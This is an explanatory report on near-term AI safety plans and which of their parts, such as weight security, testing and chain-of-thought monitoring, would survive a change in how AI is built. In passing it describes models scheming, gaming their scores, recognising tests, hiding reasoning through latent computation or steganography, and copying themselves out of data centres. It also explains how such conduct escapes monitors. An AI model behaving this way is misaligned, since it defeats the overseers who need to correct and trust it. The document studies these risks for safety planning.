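# Which parts of near-term AI safety plans would survive a change in how AI is built

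## What near-term safety plans contain and what they assume about future AI

Near-term AI safety plans are published proposals for avoiding catastrophe if AI able to replace top human researchers arrives before about 2030. They come from AI companies, nonprofits and individual researchers. Typical measures include guarding the files that make up a model, testing models for dangerous abilities, reading models' written reasoning, and setting rules between governments.

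Near-term safety plans are mostly designed for today's large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers call the basic recipe for the most capable AI systems (the architecture, the training method and the main inputs) a paradigm. If the paradigm changed, some safety measures would presumably keep working and others would stop, perhaps with little time to replace them. Knowing in advance which are which helps because some measures, especially in security, take years to put in place.

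### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is converted into a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists one after another, producing intermediate results called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. The final output is a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Almost all current models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, in which the calculation for each token draws on the tokens before it.

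Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. Developers run trillions of tokens of mostly human-written text through the network, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 50% and about 4.6 when *p* is 1%. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. With enough training, the network picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction.

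Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning requires a score rather than example answers. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is graded (against an answer key, or by a program that runs the code, a human rater, or another model), and training makes the token sequences that scored well more likely. This can teach a model ways of working that appear in no human text, as well as ways of getting the score without doing the task.

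A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so models do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning made the chain of thought much longer and more useful in systems such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and much of their reasoning passed through text that a person could in principle read. That text may not give the real reasons for what a model does.

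Different safety methods apply to different parts of this process. The weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Researchers can inspect the activations, but may not be able to work out what they represent. Fine-tuning shapes a network that has already learned from a great deal of human writing about how people behave. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so customers use the same model that testers examined.

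### What the plans contain

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research asked what an AI company should do if it fully expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. The imagined company will carry out whatever plan it receives, but refuses to accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn thought such timelines plausible. In the post's median forecast, AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028.

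The plan requires at least two things. First, the weights must be secure by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise thieves could take the model, or the model could copy itself out, and nobody could guarantee that the copy ran under any of the other safeguards. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research, say tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims undetected by the people whose job is to catch it. The company would then have this AI do safety research, perhaps a century's worth in under a year, and use the results to make its successor safe. The plan therefore has to work for only a few years and roughly one generation of systems.

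Hobbhahn sorts the measures into two layers. The first holds what any plan needs if it is to avoid a very likely catastrophe:

- a chain of thought that stays legible (people can understand it) and faithful (it reflects the real reasons for the model's actions)
- detailed monitoring of reasoning, actions and activations
- control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model is scheming
- a much better understanding of when and why models scheme
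- evaluations of what models can do and tend to do
- physical and computer security

To keep reasoning understandable, Hobbhahn would accept models that cost twice as much to run in ordinary uses and up to five times as much in high-stakes ones. The second layer contains improved versions of current alignment training, further work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), openness about companies' safety reasoning, and a safety culture that perhaps only militaries have today. Hobbhahn put interpretability here because two or three years is too short a time to count on a breakthrough. Hobbhahn presented the plan as a low-effort list with almost no theory behind it and asked others for something better.

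Google DeepMind published a far more detailed plan in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It covers AI that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To guard against misuse by people, the plan is to test models for dangerous capabilities and, if a model has them, secure its weights, train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict access and monitor use.

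Shah and colleagues define misalignment as AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they propose two lines of defence against it. The first is to train the model on human judgements of its outputs, looking especially for cases where it fails. AI systems help people judge outputs that are too hard to judge unaided, which the paper calls amplified oversight. The second is to treat the model like an untrusted employee, with limited permissions, logging and monitoring. A monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to more capable monitors that cost more to run. Interpretability supports both lines, though Shah and colleagues considered it too immature for the uses they most wanted, such as catching a misaligned model that passes its tests. They don't cover governance, though they call it equally important, if not more so.

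A company could add nearly everything in this plan to its existing methods at short notice. Shah and colleagues chose this "anytime" approach because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, but it also ties the plan closely to the methods of 2025.

By July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* had reached Vice President JD Vance, had also proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The nonprofit calls this Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its six authors, and speaks only for himself. In the scenario, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. They raise the permitted level of AI together,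 pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses, and use those systems for years of alignment research before anyone builds something stronger.

### What the plans take for granted

Hobbhahn explicitly assumes that AGI will be a transformer with scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps) and a lot of reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn allows for better memory and other additions, but assumes the core architecture and training regime will stay the same. Hobbhahn had earlier put about a 30% chance on one possible obstacle, that models would fail to make good use of extra computing power while answering, but dropped the worry after o1 and o3.

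The assumption of no paradigm change appears in a list of deliberately conservative assumptions, alongside "no major scientific breakthroughs" in interpretability or oversight and no major treaties. But it is incautious, because a plan that works for transformers may fail for something else, whereas a plan that works without an interpretability breakthrough will also work with one. Hobbhahn does allow for one change, which is that the chain of thought may stop being legible or faithful, in which case control replaces monitoring as the main defence.

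The assumption is more plausible over a short period, since less can change in three years than in fifteen. But the period ends just as automated researchers begin to multiply the amount of AI research, presumably including research into new architectures.

Shah and colleagues list five assumptions:

1. Developers of frontier AI continue to work within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
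2. AI capabilities don't stop advancing once they match the most capable humans.
3. The timeline to highly capable AI is uncertain.
4. AI that automates research could set off accelerating growth through a feedback loop.
5. Progress is approximately continuous, with no large jumps in capability unless inputs such as computing power and research effort jump too.

The paper's extended abstract lists only four background assumptions and omits the first, so a reader who stops there would not learn that the plan depends on it. The paper defines the paradigm broadly as large-scale computing and data, learning and search as the ways to exploit them, and algorithms that make both more efficient. That covers language models and the game-playing systems that combined deep learning with search, so the assumption could still hold if a quite different network replaced the transformer.

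Shah and colleagues consider two ways they could be wrong. First, progress within the current paradigm might stall. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but so would much of the danger, so the approach would fail fairly gracefully. Second, a new paradigm might take over, which they doubt, mainly because the current one has such a lead in money, expertise and results. In that case they would have to reconsider their approach fundamentally, and many of the plans in the paper "will no longer be appropriate", though they don't list which ones.

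The paper's approach to blocking misuse also depends on dangerous capabilities appearing first in frontier models from centralised developers. If such capabilities arose from several components working together, each easy to reproduce, safeguards on any one component would achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them. A model that learned powerfully enough during use could drift from the goals it learned in training, which might invalidate any safety that came from training. Shah and colleagues set this risk aside for later work, partly because transformers give up some capacity for long step-by-step computation in exchange for fast parallel pretraining. They thought such powerful learning might need significant architectural innovation, which is a reason to worry more about this risk in architectures that replace transformers.

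Plan A also starts from systems like today's. In Alexander's account, the genius-level AIs of the 2030s are close enough to current ones that current alignment techniques may more or less work on them. If the techniques fail, data centre security should still contain a system of that level. Connections are slow enough that copying out the weights would take decades, guards search people at the doors, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything. Chains of thought stay readable because, with the race over, nobody has a reason to give up that readability.

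Plan A treats the way AI is built as partly a policy choice. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's central rule, under which governments let each other see all AI research, including architecture designs, and can agree to ban what they dislike. One reader commented below AI Futures Project's announcement that most progress in the scenario comes from added computing power, and that better algorithms are deliberately held back. Hobbhahn assumes that the way AI is built won't change, and Shah and colleagues argue that it probably won't, while Plan A would try to keep it from changing too fast.

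They need to succeed at this because the treaty depends on it. Alexander reports the project's estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A much more efficient way of training AI would shorten that time. Alexander grants that no agreement of this kind can work once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

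One critic commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find such an algorithm, and that open publication would then spread it everywhere. Another commenter replied that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would keep small laboratories out. A commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) added that sudden architectural improvements that work on little computing power seem rare, since people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is a fair point about any single year, but it is less reassuring over the fourteen years to 2040, because one such discovery would be enough.

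Plan A allows for a new paradigm near the end. In Alexander's best case, researchers eventually replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that they can prove things about. They would make this change deliberately, as a result of the alignment research.

### Seven components and the common sorting

Seven components recur across the plans under various names. The last column of the table gives the common view of how a change of paradigm would affect each one.

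| Component | Where it appears | Common view |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights and laboratories | A minimum goal for Hobbhahn; the guarded data centres of Plan A | Survives |
| Governance rules | The US–China agreement in Plan A | Survives |
| Behavioural testing (judging a system from its outputs and actions alone) | Evaluations in Hobbhahn's first layer; capability tests for Shah and colleagues | Survives |
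| Institutional capacity (people and procedures able to act on a warning) | Safety culture in Hobbhahn's second layer; the auditors of Plan A | Survives |
| Character training (giving a model stable values and manners) | Part of the alignment training in all three plans | Fails |
| Internals-based methods (reading or changing activations or weights) | Activation monitors for Hobbhahn; interpretability for Shah and colleagues | Fails |
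| Reliance on readable reasoning | Hobbhahn's first layer; the monitored chains of thought in Plan A | Fails |

Character training is the least visible of these in the plans, which mostly refer to alignment or safety training in general. But companies treat it as a separate field. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Character team at Anthropic alongside its teams for interpretability, control and alignment evaluations.

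The four components that would supposedly survive deal with a model's surroundings or its outward behaviour, which any powerful AI will have. The other three depend on how present models acquire their habits and how they compute. Hobbhahn takes a similar view, asking for high security "under all circumstances" and strong evaluations whether or not reasoning stays legible. Readable reasoning looks the most vulnerable of the seven to such a change. Schulz (2025) proposed a two-step safety case: show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then show that monitoring would detect any dangerous capabilities that the chain of thought makes possible. If a model did its long reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, there would be nothing to monitor in the second step.

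The plans themselves give some grounds for doubting this hypothesis. The treaty in Plan A counts as governance, which is supposedly safe, but it works only while dangerous AI needs enormous data centres. Hobbhahn expects that legible reasoning may disappear even without a change of paradigm. Test results describe the system as it was when overseers tested it, so they are less useful if the system keeps learning after release. Whether a component survives may depend more on what exactly changes in how AI is built than on which side of the table it is on.

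## What counts as a change of paradigm, and what it means to survive one

Researchers disagree about how large a change in AI would count as a new paradigm. They use at least three definitions, and the same new system could be an ordinary improvement under one and a complete break under another.

Google DeepMind's definition, large-scale learning and search, is the broadest. Shah and colleagues also include the tools and scaffolding around a model, and want their plan to withstand changes to them. A big change of architecture can fit within this definition, as one already has in image recognition. For years the best systems were convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions, and they overtook convolutional networks only once the pretraining data had grown well beyond a million images. Shah and colleagues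 treat this shift as an example of the current paradigm at work.

Hobbhahn's definition is much narrower: replacing the transformer or its training regime is a change of paradigm, but adding better memory is not.

A third definition is based on the order of training and allows any architecture. Under this definition, a system belongs to the language-model family if developers first use gradient descent to train it on a large amount of data about the world, including text, and then fine-tune it or apply reinforcement learning.

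Suppose a company replaced the transformer with a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, and trained it exactly as before. The paradigm would have changed under Hobbhahn's definition but not under the other two. Now suppose another company kept its transformer but let it build up a memory while in use, until most of its ability came from that memory. Hobbhahn's definition would not count this as a change of paradigm, because the model would still be a transformer, only with better memory. DeepMind's definition wouldn't count it either. The training-order definition would, because most of what the model could do would no longer come from pretraining and fine-tuning.

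So two forecasters can expect the same systems and still disagree about whether the paradigm will change by 2030. A planner also couldn't use their answers to work out which safety measures will still work, because a measure can stop working even when the paradigm stays the same under all three definitions. For example, every developer is already trying to make models better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at this after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

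### Supporting properties

It is more useful to take each component of a plan separately and work out what it relies on. A supporting property is a feature of an AI system, or of how developers build it, without which the component stops working. Five of them matter for most of the components in near-term plans:

- Reasoning in text: the model works through hard problems in words that a monitor can read.
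- Pretraining on human text: the model starts out with habits learned from human writing, and character training can strengthen some of these and weaken others.
- Weights fixed after release: customers use the same system that testers examined.
- Large central training runs: only a few organisations can build the most dangerous systems, and they need data centres that inspectors can find.
- A single identifiable model: there is one thing to test, to guard and, after an accident, to investigate.

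A component is paradigm-robust if all the properties that support it persist through a given change, and paradigm-specific if the change removes any of them. Both terms apply only relative to a particular change.

Some components depend on other properties. Amplified oversight produces judgements of a model's actions, and mainly needs a system that learns from them. Shah and colleagues say they need an accurate way to score those actions because they expect learning and search to remain central to AI. Amplified oversight should therefore survive most changes that fit within DeepMind's broad definition. A change of architecture that DeepMind would hardly call a new paradigm could end chain-of-thought monitoring, which is part of the same plan.

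### Six candidate changes

The table compares six possible changes with the five properties. Few frontier systems of these kinds exist yet, so most entries are judgements about how such systems would work.

| Change | Reasoning in text | Pretraining on human text | Weights fixed after release | Large central training runs | A single identifiable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depth (running the same layers several times before writing a token) | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
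| Full latent reasoning (multi-step reasoning in internal numbers instead of text) | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Continual learning (learning that goes on after release) | Kept if memories are text | Weakened | Lost, at least in effect | Weakened | Weakened |
| Agency learned before world knowledge | Probably lost | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Neurosymbolic hybrids (networks joined to explicit rules or programs) | Partly replaced by formal steps | Weakened | Kept | Uncertain | Weakened |
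| Collectives of models | Kept if members communicate in text | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Lost |

A limit on how many steps of reasoning a transformer can do without writing text has helped overseers. Recurrent depth raises this limit, and full latent reasoning removes it. Within a transformer, information passes upwards through the layers. As Tomek Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains, a result from an upper layer can get back to the lower layers only through the tokens that the model writes. A network with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something down. If it ran those layers eight times per token, it could do about 800.

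Recurrent depth has apparently reached the market. A TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else being equal, until interpretability offers as much insight. That would preserve the reliance on written reasoning only for as long as developers choose to follow the advice.

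Continual learning could take a mild or a severe form. In the mild form, the model keeps notes in a text file, which the developer can read, limit and delete. In the severe form, the model's weights keep changing, or it stores memories as lists of numbers, and it can drift far from the version that testers examined. Even if the weights stay fixed, a large enough memory can change what the system does. Copies of the model with different experiences also become different systems, so a developer with a million customers may no longer have one model to examine.

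A system that learned agency first would learn to pursue goals by trial and error before it knew much about the world. Language models learn in the opposite order. By the time reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on a vast amount of text about what people want, permit and condemn. A system without that background might reason in a form people can't read, since nothing in its training would favour English. Developers could teach it English later, but they would be adding human concepts to a system that already had goals.

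Some changes could make parts of oversight easier. In a neurosymbolic hybrid, some of the reasoning might consist of formal steps that a program can check, which would be better evidence than reasoning written in English. But if much of the system's ability came from ordinary software instead of weights that are expensive to train, rules based on the size of training runs could fail to cover it.

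Collectives are groups of models that can do far more together than any member can alone, as a company can do more than its employees could separately. Testing one member would reveal little about how the group behaves. Reorganising the group could also change its behaviour without changing any member's weights.

Full latent reasoning and early agency fit the common view of what would survive well, because they remove properties in the first two columns of the table, on which monitoring of reasoning and character training depend, and leave the other three alone. Continual learning and collectives mostly damage properties in the last three columns, which support pre-release testing, weight security and many governance rules, and they may leave readable reasoning intact. The common view therefore seems to assume a change in how a model thinks. If the change were in when the system learns, or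 in how many parts it has, some of the supposedly safe components would be at greater risk than the supposedly fragile ones.

### Four outcomes for a component

A component that loses a supporting property isn't necessarily useless. There are four possible outcomes:

1. It works unchanged. A test of whether a system can write working software runs in the same way whatever is inside the system.
2. It works after re-fitting, which means rebuilding a method for a new kind of system while keeping its idea. A probe is a small program that detects a concept in a model's activations. An old probe won't work on a new network, but researchers can train another on the new activations.
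3. It keeps only its purpose. If a model stops writing out its reasoning, overseers still need to know what it intends, but they have to find out in some entirely different way.
4. It fails without anyone noticing. A personality test that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about another kind of AI, yet still produce a score.

Much research on language models falls under re-fitting. In one common experiment, researchers give a model a hidden goal and see whether auditors can find it. They could repeat this on any system they can train to do specific things. The old results might not hold, but the question and much of the experimental set-up would carry over. AI coding assistants could do a lot of the rebuilding.

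Re-fitting still takes time, and near-term plans have little to spare. Hobbhahn's imagined company accepts delays of at most three months, so if a probe took six months to rebuild and validate, the company would release its new system without one. A method that researchers could eventually rebuild may therefore be no more useful to a near-term plan than one they could never rebuild.

Unnoticed failure is the worst outcome because overseers go on treating the results as evidence. Suppose that 10% of new systems are dangerous, and that a test fails 90% of the dangerous ones and passes 90% of the safe ones. Among systems that pass, the proportion that are dangerous is

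(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

Then a new kind of AI arrives on which the test doesn't work. The test now passes 90% of systems whether they are dangerous or not. A pass therefore carries no information, and the risk after one is still 10%. The overseers don't know this and believe it is 1.2%. They might release a system that they would have held back if they'd had no test.

If the test had visibly stopped working, the company would know it had a gap and could restrict the system or start work on a replacement. When a failure goes unnoticed, the company keeps funding and staffing the old method, and nobody looks for a new one. Regularly checking whether the properties a component depends on still hold won't save the component, but it can reveal that the component has failed.

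### How secure the properties are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has examined many of these properties in detail in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They considered five sources of evidence about an AI system: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, its memory, and training that makes it more honest about itself. For each source, they listed the properties that oversight relies on, how those properties could weaken, and what developers could do to preserve them.

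UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and concludes that the foundations of oversight will probably erode unless somebody intervenes. Oversight relies on properties that today's systems happen to have but later ones may not. For example, today's models reason in text, have only a limited ability to game evaluations, and have some internal representations that people can interpret. Newer methods, such as training models to confess what they have done, aren't yet mature enough to fill the gaps.

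The team also rated the likelihood and severity of each problem. According to Taylor's summary, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity rating is for problems that would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. These ratings are the team's judgements, and its interviewees disagreed about some of the largest questions, including whether latent reasoning will take over. Taylor personally thinks overseers can usually catch today's models when they deliberately misbehave, but suspects that we may be "playing on easy-mode".

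AISI has since gathered evidence on part of the forecast. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the properties that make models monitorable, which the institute had tracked in frontier models before their release. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. Six months is a short period, and monitoring is only one part of oversight, but the results point in the direction the experts expected.

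Several of the pressures in *Loss of Oversight* don't require a new paradigm. Developers train models for longer, the models become more capable, and companies give them more freedom in more complicated settings. New ways of building AI are another pressure. A component of a safety plan could therefore survive every change in the table and still be unreliable. For example, models are getting better at recognising tests, which weakens behavioural testing even if the architecture never changes.

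Some of this damage could turn into the fourth outcome. UK AISI warns that many of the relevant properties aren't routinely tracked, so oversight could weaken without anyone noticing. It wants developers to state which properties their safety claims depend on, and to forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments don't "silently expire". This precaution seems to require little extra work, since a company already needs to know these properties to fully understand its own safety case.

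### Components that need several properties at once

Many components rely on more than one property. Imagine a method for checking a model that works only if the model reasons in text, keeps its weights fixed and exists as a single identifiable system. Give these properties invented chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 of surviving until 2030. If they are independent, so that losing one says nothing about whether the others are lost, the method survives with probability

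0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378.

Each property is more likely than not to last, but the method probably won't.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a single new design could remove several properties together. In the most favourable case, the other properties disappear only in the 40% of possible futures where text reasoning also disappears, so the method survives in the remaining 60%. In the least favourable case, the losses never overlap, so the method fails in 80% of futures (40%, 30% and 10% added together) and survives in only 20%. Without knowing how the properties are related, a planner can say only that the method's chance of surviving is between 20% and 60%.

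Correlated losses help a single method that depends on several properties at once, but they make backups less useful. Suppose a company has two methods, each with a 0.378 chance of surviving, and needs only one of them to work. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.622², or about 0.61. If they rely on the same three properties, they survive or fail together, and the chance stays at 0.378. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons, which anyone designing a plan with several layers of defence needs to know.

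When a method's chance of survival is a product like this one, the largest possible gain comes from removing the requirement least likely to hold. With these invented numbers, redesigning the method so that it no longer needed readable text would raise its chance of survival from 0.378 to 0.63, while making the single-model property certain would raise it to only 0.42. If researchers could re-fit the method in half of the futures where text reasoning disappeared, the first factor would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the overall chance to about 0.50.

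### Whether present safety work carries over

Doubts about whether safety work will outlast the current paradigm predate ChatGPT. A 2018 version of the argument describes a "paradigmatic gap". Researchers were then studying safety problems in small reinforcement-learning systems, partly in the hope that the solutions would apply to far more powerful AI. If powerful AI turned out not to resemble those systems, the problems might disappear, or the solutions might depend on features of machine learning that were about to go out of use.

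The argument rests on a comparison with horses. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 of them, and their manure, urine and carcasses were a serious public health problem. A sensible city planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste, but the problem ended when electric trolleys and then cars replaced the horses. Cars brought exhaust fumes and new kinds of accident, which no expert on horses could have prepared for. Some old problems remained, such as collisions with pedestrians, but the new solutions, including traffic lights and airbags, had little to do with controlling a runaway horse.

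The prediction was that decades of progress would make obsolete most features such as the separation of training from deployment, reinforcement learning, gradient descent, and the idea that systems pursue separate tasks. Eight years later, gradient descent and reinforcement learning are still central to the strongest systems, and most models still finish training before release. This doesn't refute a prediction about decades, but it suggests that a paradigm's most basic features can last longer than the systems built on them.

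The way AI is built has nevertheless changed a lot since 2018. Many safety experiments at that time used agents that learned from scratch in simple simulated worlds, whereas today's leading systems begin by learning from human text. This was a change of paradigm under both Hobbhahn's definition and the training-order definition, so it offers a partial test of the argument.

Some of the work carried over very well. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. A model learned to predict people's choices, and its predictions served as the score for reinforcement learning. Developers later used the same idea to turn language models into assistants, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. The method needed a system that could learn from a score and people who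 could compare two results, so it suited writing about as well as robot control. The worry that systems would find ways to score well without doing the task survived too.

Other work lasted less well. Small grid-like worlds, in which researchers tested whether an agent avoided side effects or allowed people to switch it off, are of little direct use for testing a system that writes software. The problems they illustrated remain, but researchers have had to design new tests. This is the third outcome, in which a component keeps only its purpose. One transition is weak evidence, and it is easy to remember the successes, but the record looks more like a mixture of outcomes than a complete loss of earlier work.

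The comparison with horses also leaves out that language models would probably help to build whatever replaces them, whereas horses didn't design cars. Language models already do much of the programming at AI companies. Trustworthy models can help to test and monitor their successors, while untrustworthy ones could sabotage that work or pass on their own aims. Better alignment of today's models could therefore reduce the danger from a different kind of AI, even if none of the alignment methods applied to it directly. However, more helpful models may also bring the new kind of AI sooner.

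The argument's force depends heavily on how long the work has to last. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 5% chance of a change that makes a particular method useless. The method would then have an 86% chance of lasting three years, a 49% chance of lasting fourteen and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The paradigmatic gap is thus a stronger objection to research meant for the distant future than to a plan for the next three years. But a constant 5% probably understates the risk to near-term plans, since automated researchers could push the yearly chance up sharply towards the end of the period those plans cover.

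## Monitoring a model's readable reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second program, usually another language model, reads what a model writes while it works and flags signs of harmful intent. The developer can then block the model's next action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, reports that such monitors had already caught models gaming their scoring or obeying instructions that an attacker had planted on a web page. The models often wrote in plain English that they were doing so.

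An overseer who reads a model's reasoning learns much more than one who sees only its actions. If a model deletes a file, that could be an accident, a sensible clean-up or sabotage, and the reasoning just before the deletion often shows which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper on the same work, adds that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

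A model's written reasoning is informative partly because developers try not to grade it. In reinforcement learning they reward only the result, so the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview mainly to avoid pressure to grade it. If customers could read the reasoning, some of it would embarrass the company, which would then be tempted to train those parts away.

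Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down its plans. On hard tasks, it may be unable to succeed without doing so (necessity). On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning from habit (propensity). A monitor that relies on habit will catch some misbehaviour, but a transcript that shows none is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done the incriminating reasoning without writing it down. The transcript is much stronger evidence when the model needs to write out its reasoning to succeed, and that need comes from the way transformers compute.

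### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Because each layer in a transformer passes its results only to later layers, a network with 100 layers can take at most about 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. A longer prompt lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit.

A network with *d* layers can do at most *d* sequential steps in one run, so a task that needs *S* steps in strict sequence takes at least *S*/*d* runs. A 100-layer model needs at least 10 runs for a 1,000-step task, and it has to carry its progress from one run to the next in the tokens it writes. In practice it needs far more than 10, because it uses many of its layers for other work, such as figuring out what a pronoun refers to, and because a single token holds very little information.

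The number of layers limits how much silent reasoning a model can do, and a given model may be well below that limit. One network may need 40 layers for a sum that another has learned to do in 10. Better training can therefore improve a model's silent reasoning without adding layers.

The argument shows that information has to pass through the tokens, but not that people can understand that information. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that today's models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. So chain-of-thought monitoring depends on at least two properties of a model, reasoning in text and pretraining on human text.

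Schulz distinguishes the two corresponding failures. Reasoning can move entirely out of the text and into the network's internal numbers, and researchers informally call such reasoning neuralese. It can also stay in the text but in a form that people can't follow. Schulz divides this encoded reasoning into linguistic drift (the wording gradually moves away from ordinary language), steganography (a message is hidden inside innocent-looking text) and alien reasoning (the way of thinking is foreign to people).

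Even if all of a model's reasoning were readable, monitoring it would still miss some harmful acts, because they take very little thought. An AI that already has permission to pay a company's suppliers doesn't need a long plan to send the money somewhere else. Korbak and colleagues expect the worst risks, such as a model copying itself out of a data centre unnoticed, to require a lot of planning. But they leave the question open, and it gets harder as people trust AI with more high-stakes work.

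### How latent reasoning removes the need for text

Recurrent depth lets a network take more sequential steps per token by reusing its layers, without adding weights. If the 100-layer network goes through its layers twice before each token, it can take 200 steps in sequence, and the 1,000-step task needs 5 runs instead of 10. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that getting better performance from a smaller, cheaper model is commercially attractive.

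With two loops the model still has to write out a good deal of its reasoning, but with ten it could in theory do the whole task and write only the answer. Recurrent depth thus gradually reduces the need for written reasoning, and there is no obvious number of loops at which a developer would realise it had gone too far.

Full latent reasoning removes the ceiling. At the end of each run, the model feeds its activations straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It can repeat this for as long as the developer allows, and its working memory is a list of numbers.

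This is tempting because a token carries so little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A list of 10,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits. A network would use only part of that capacity, but even 1% of it is nearly a hundred times what a token can hold.

If a frontier model reasoned this way, its overseers couldn't re-fit a chain-of-thought monitor to it, because there would be no text to read. They would have to interpret the numbers with internals-based methods, which is much harder. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrids that do some reasoning internally and some in writing. Monitoring a hybrid's written reasoning would be useful only if the dangerous parts appeared there.

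### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt also thought the model appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

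OpenAI hasn't published Astra's architecture or confirmed the report outright. Pachocki replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim noted that Pachocki hadn't denied that the model uses recurrence. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

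If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented number), Astra could take at most 200 steps per token, so it would still have to write out some of its reasoning to solve a problem that needed a thousand steps. That is far from full latent reasoning, as some of the people who had been most alarmed acknowledged. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the report very bad if true, then welcomed what seemed to be only a minor increase in depth. But Pachocki's figure compares Astra with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or how much better it has become at using its depth.

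Measurements are more helpful here than the architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. In ordinary tests, which gave the model no reason to hide anything, most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter and less informative chains of thought. When Astra wrote at length, monitors mostly did about as well as they had on Sol, with exceptions in a few tests, including one on destructive actions. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol in several tests, but OpenAI attributes some of these gains to the monitors' mistakes about Sol. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra.

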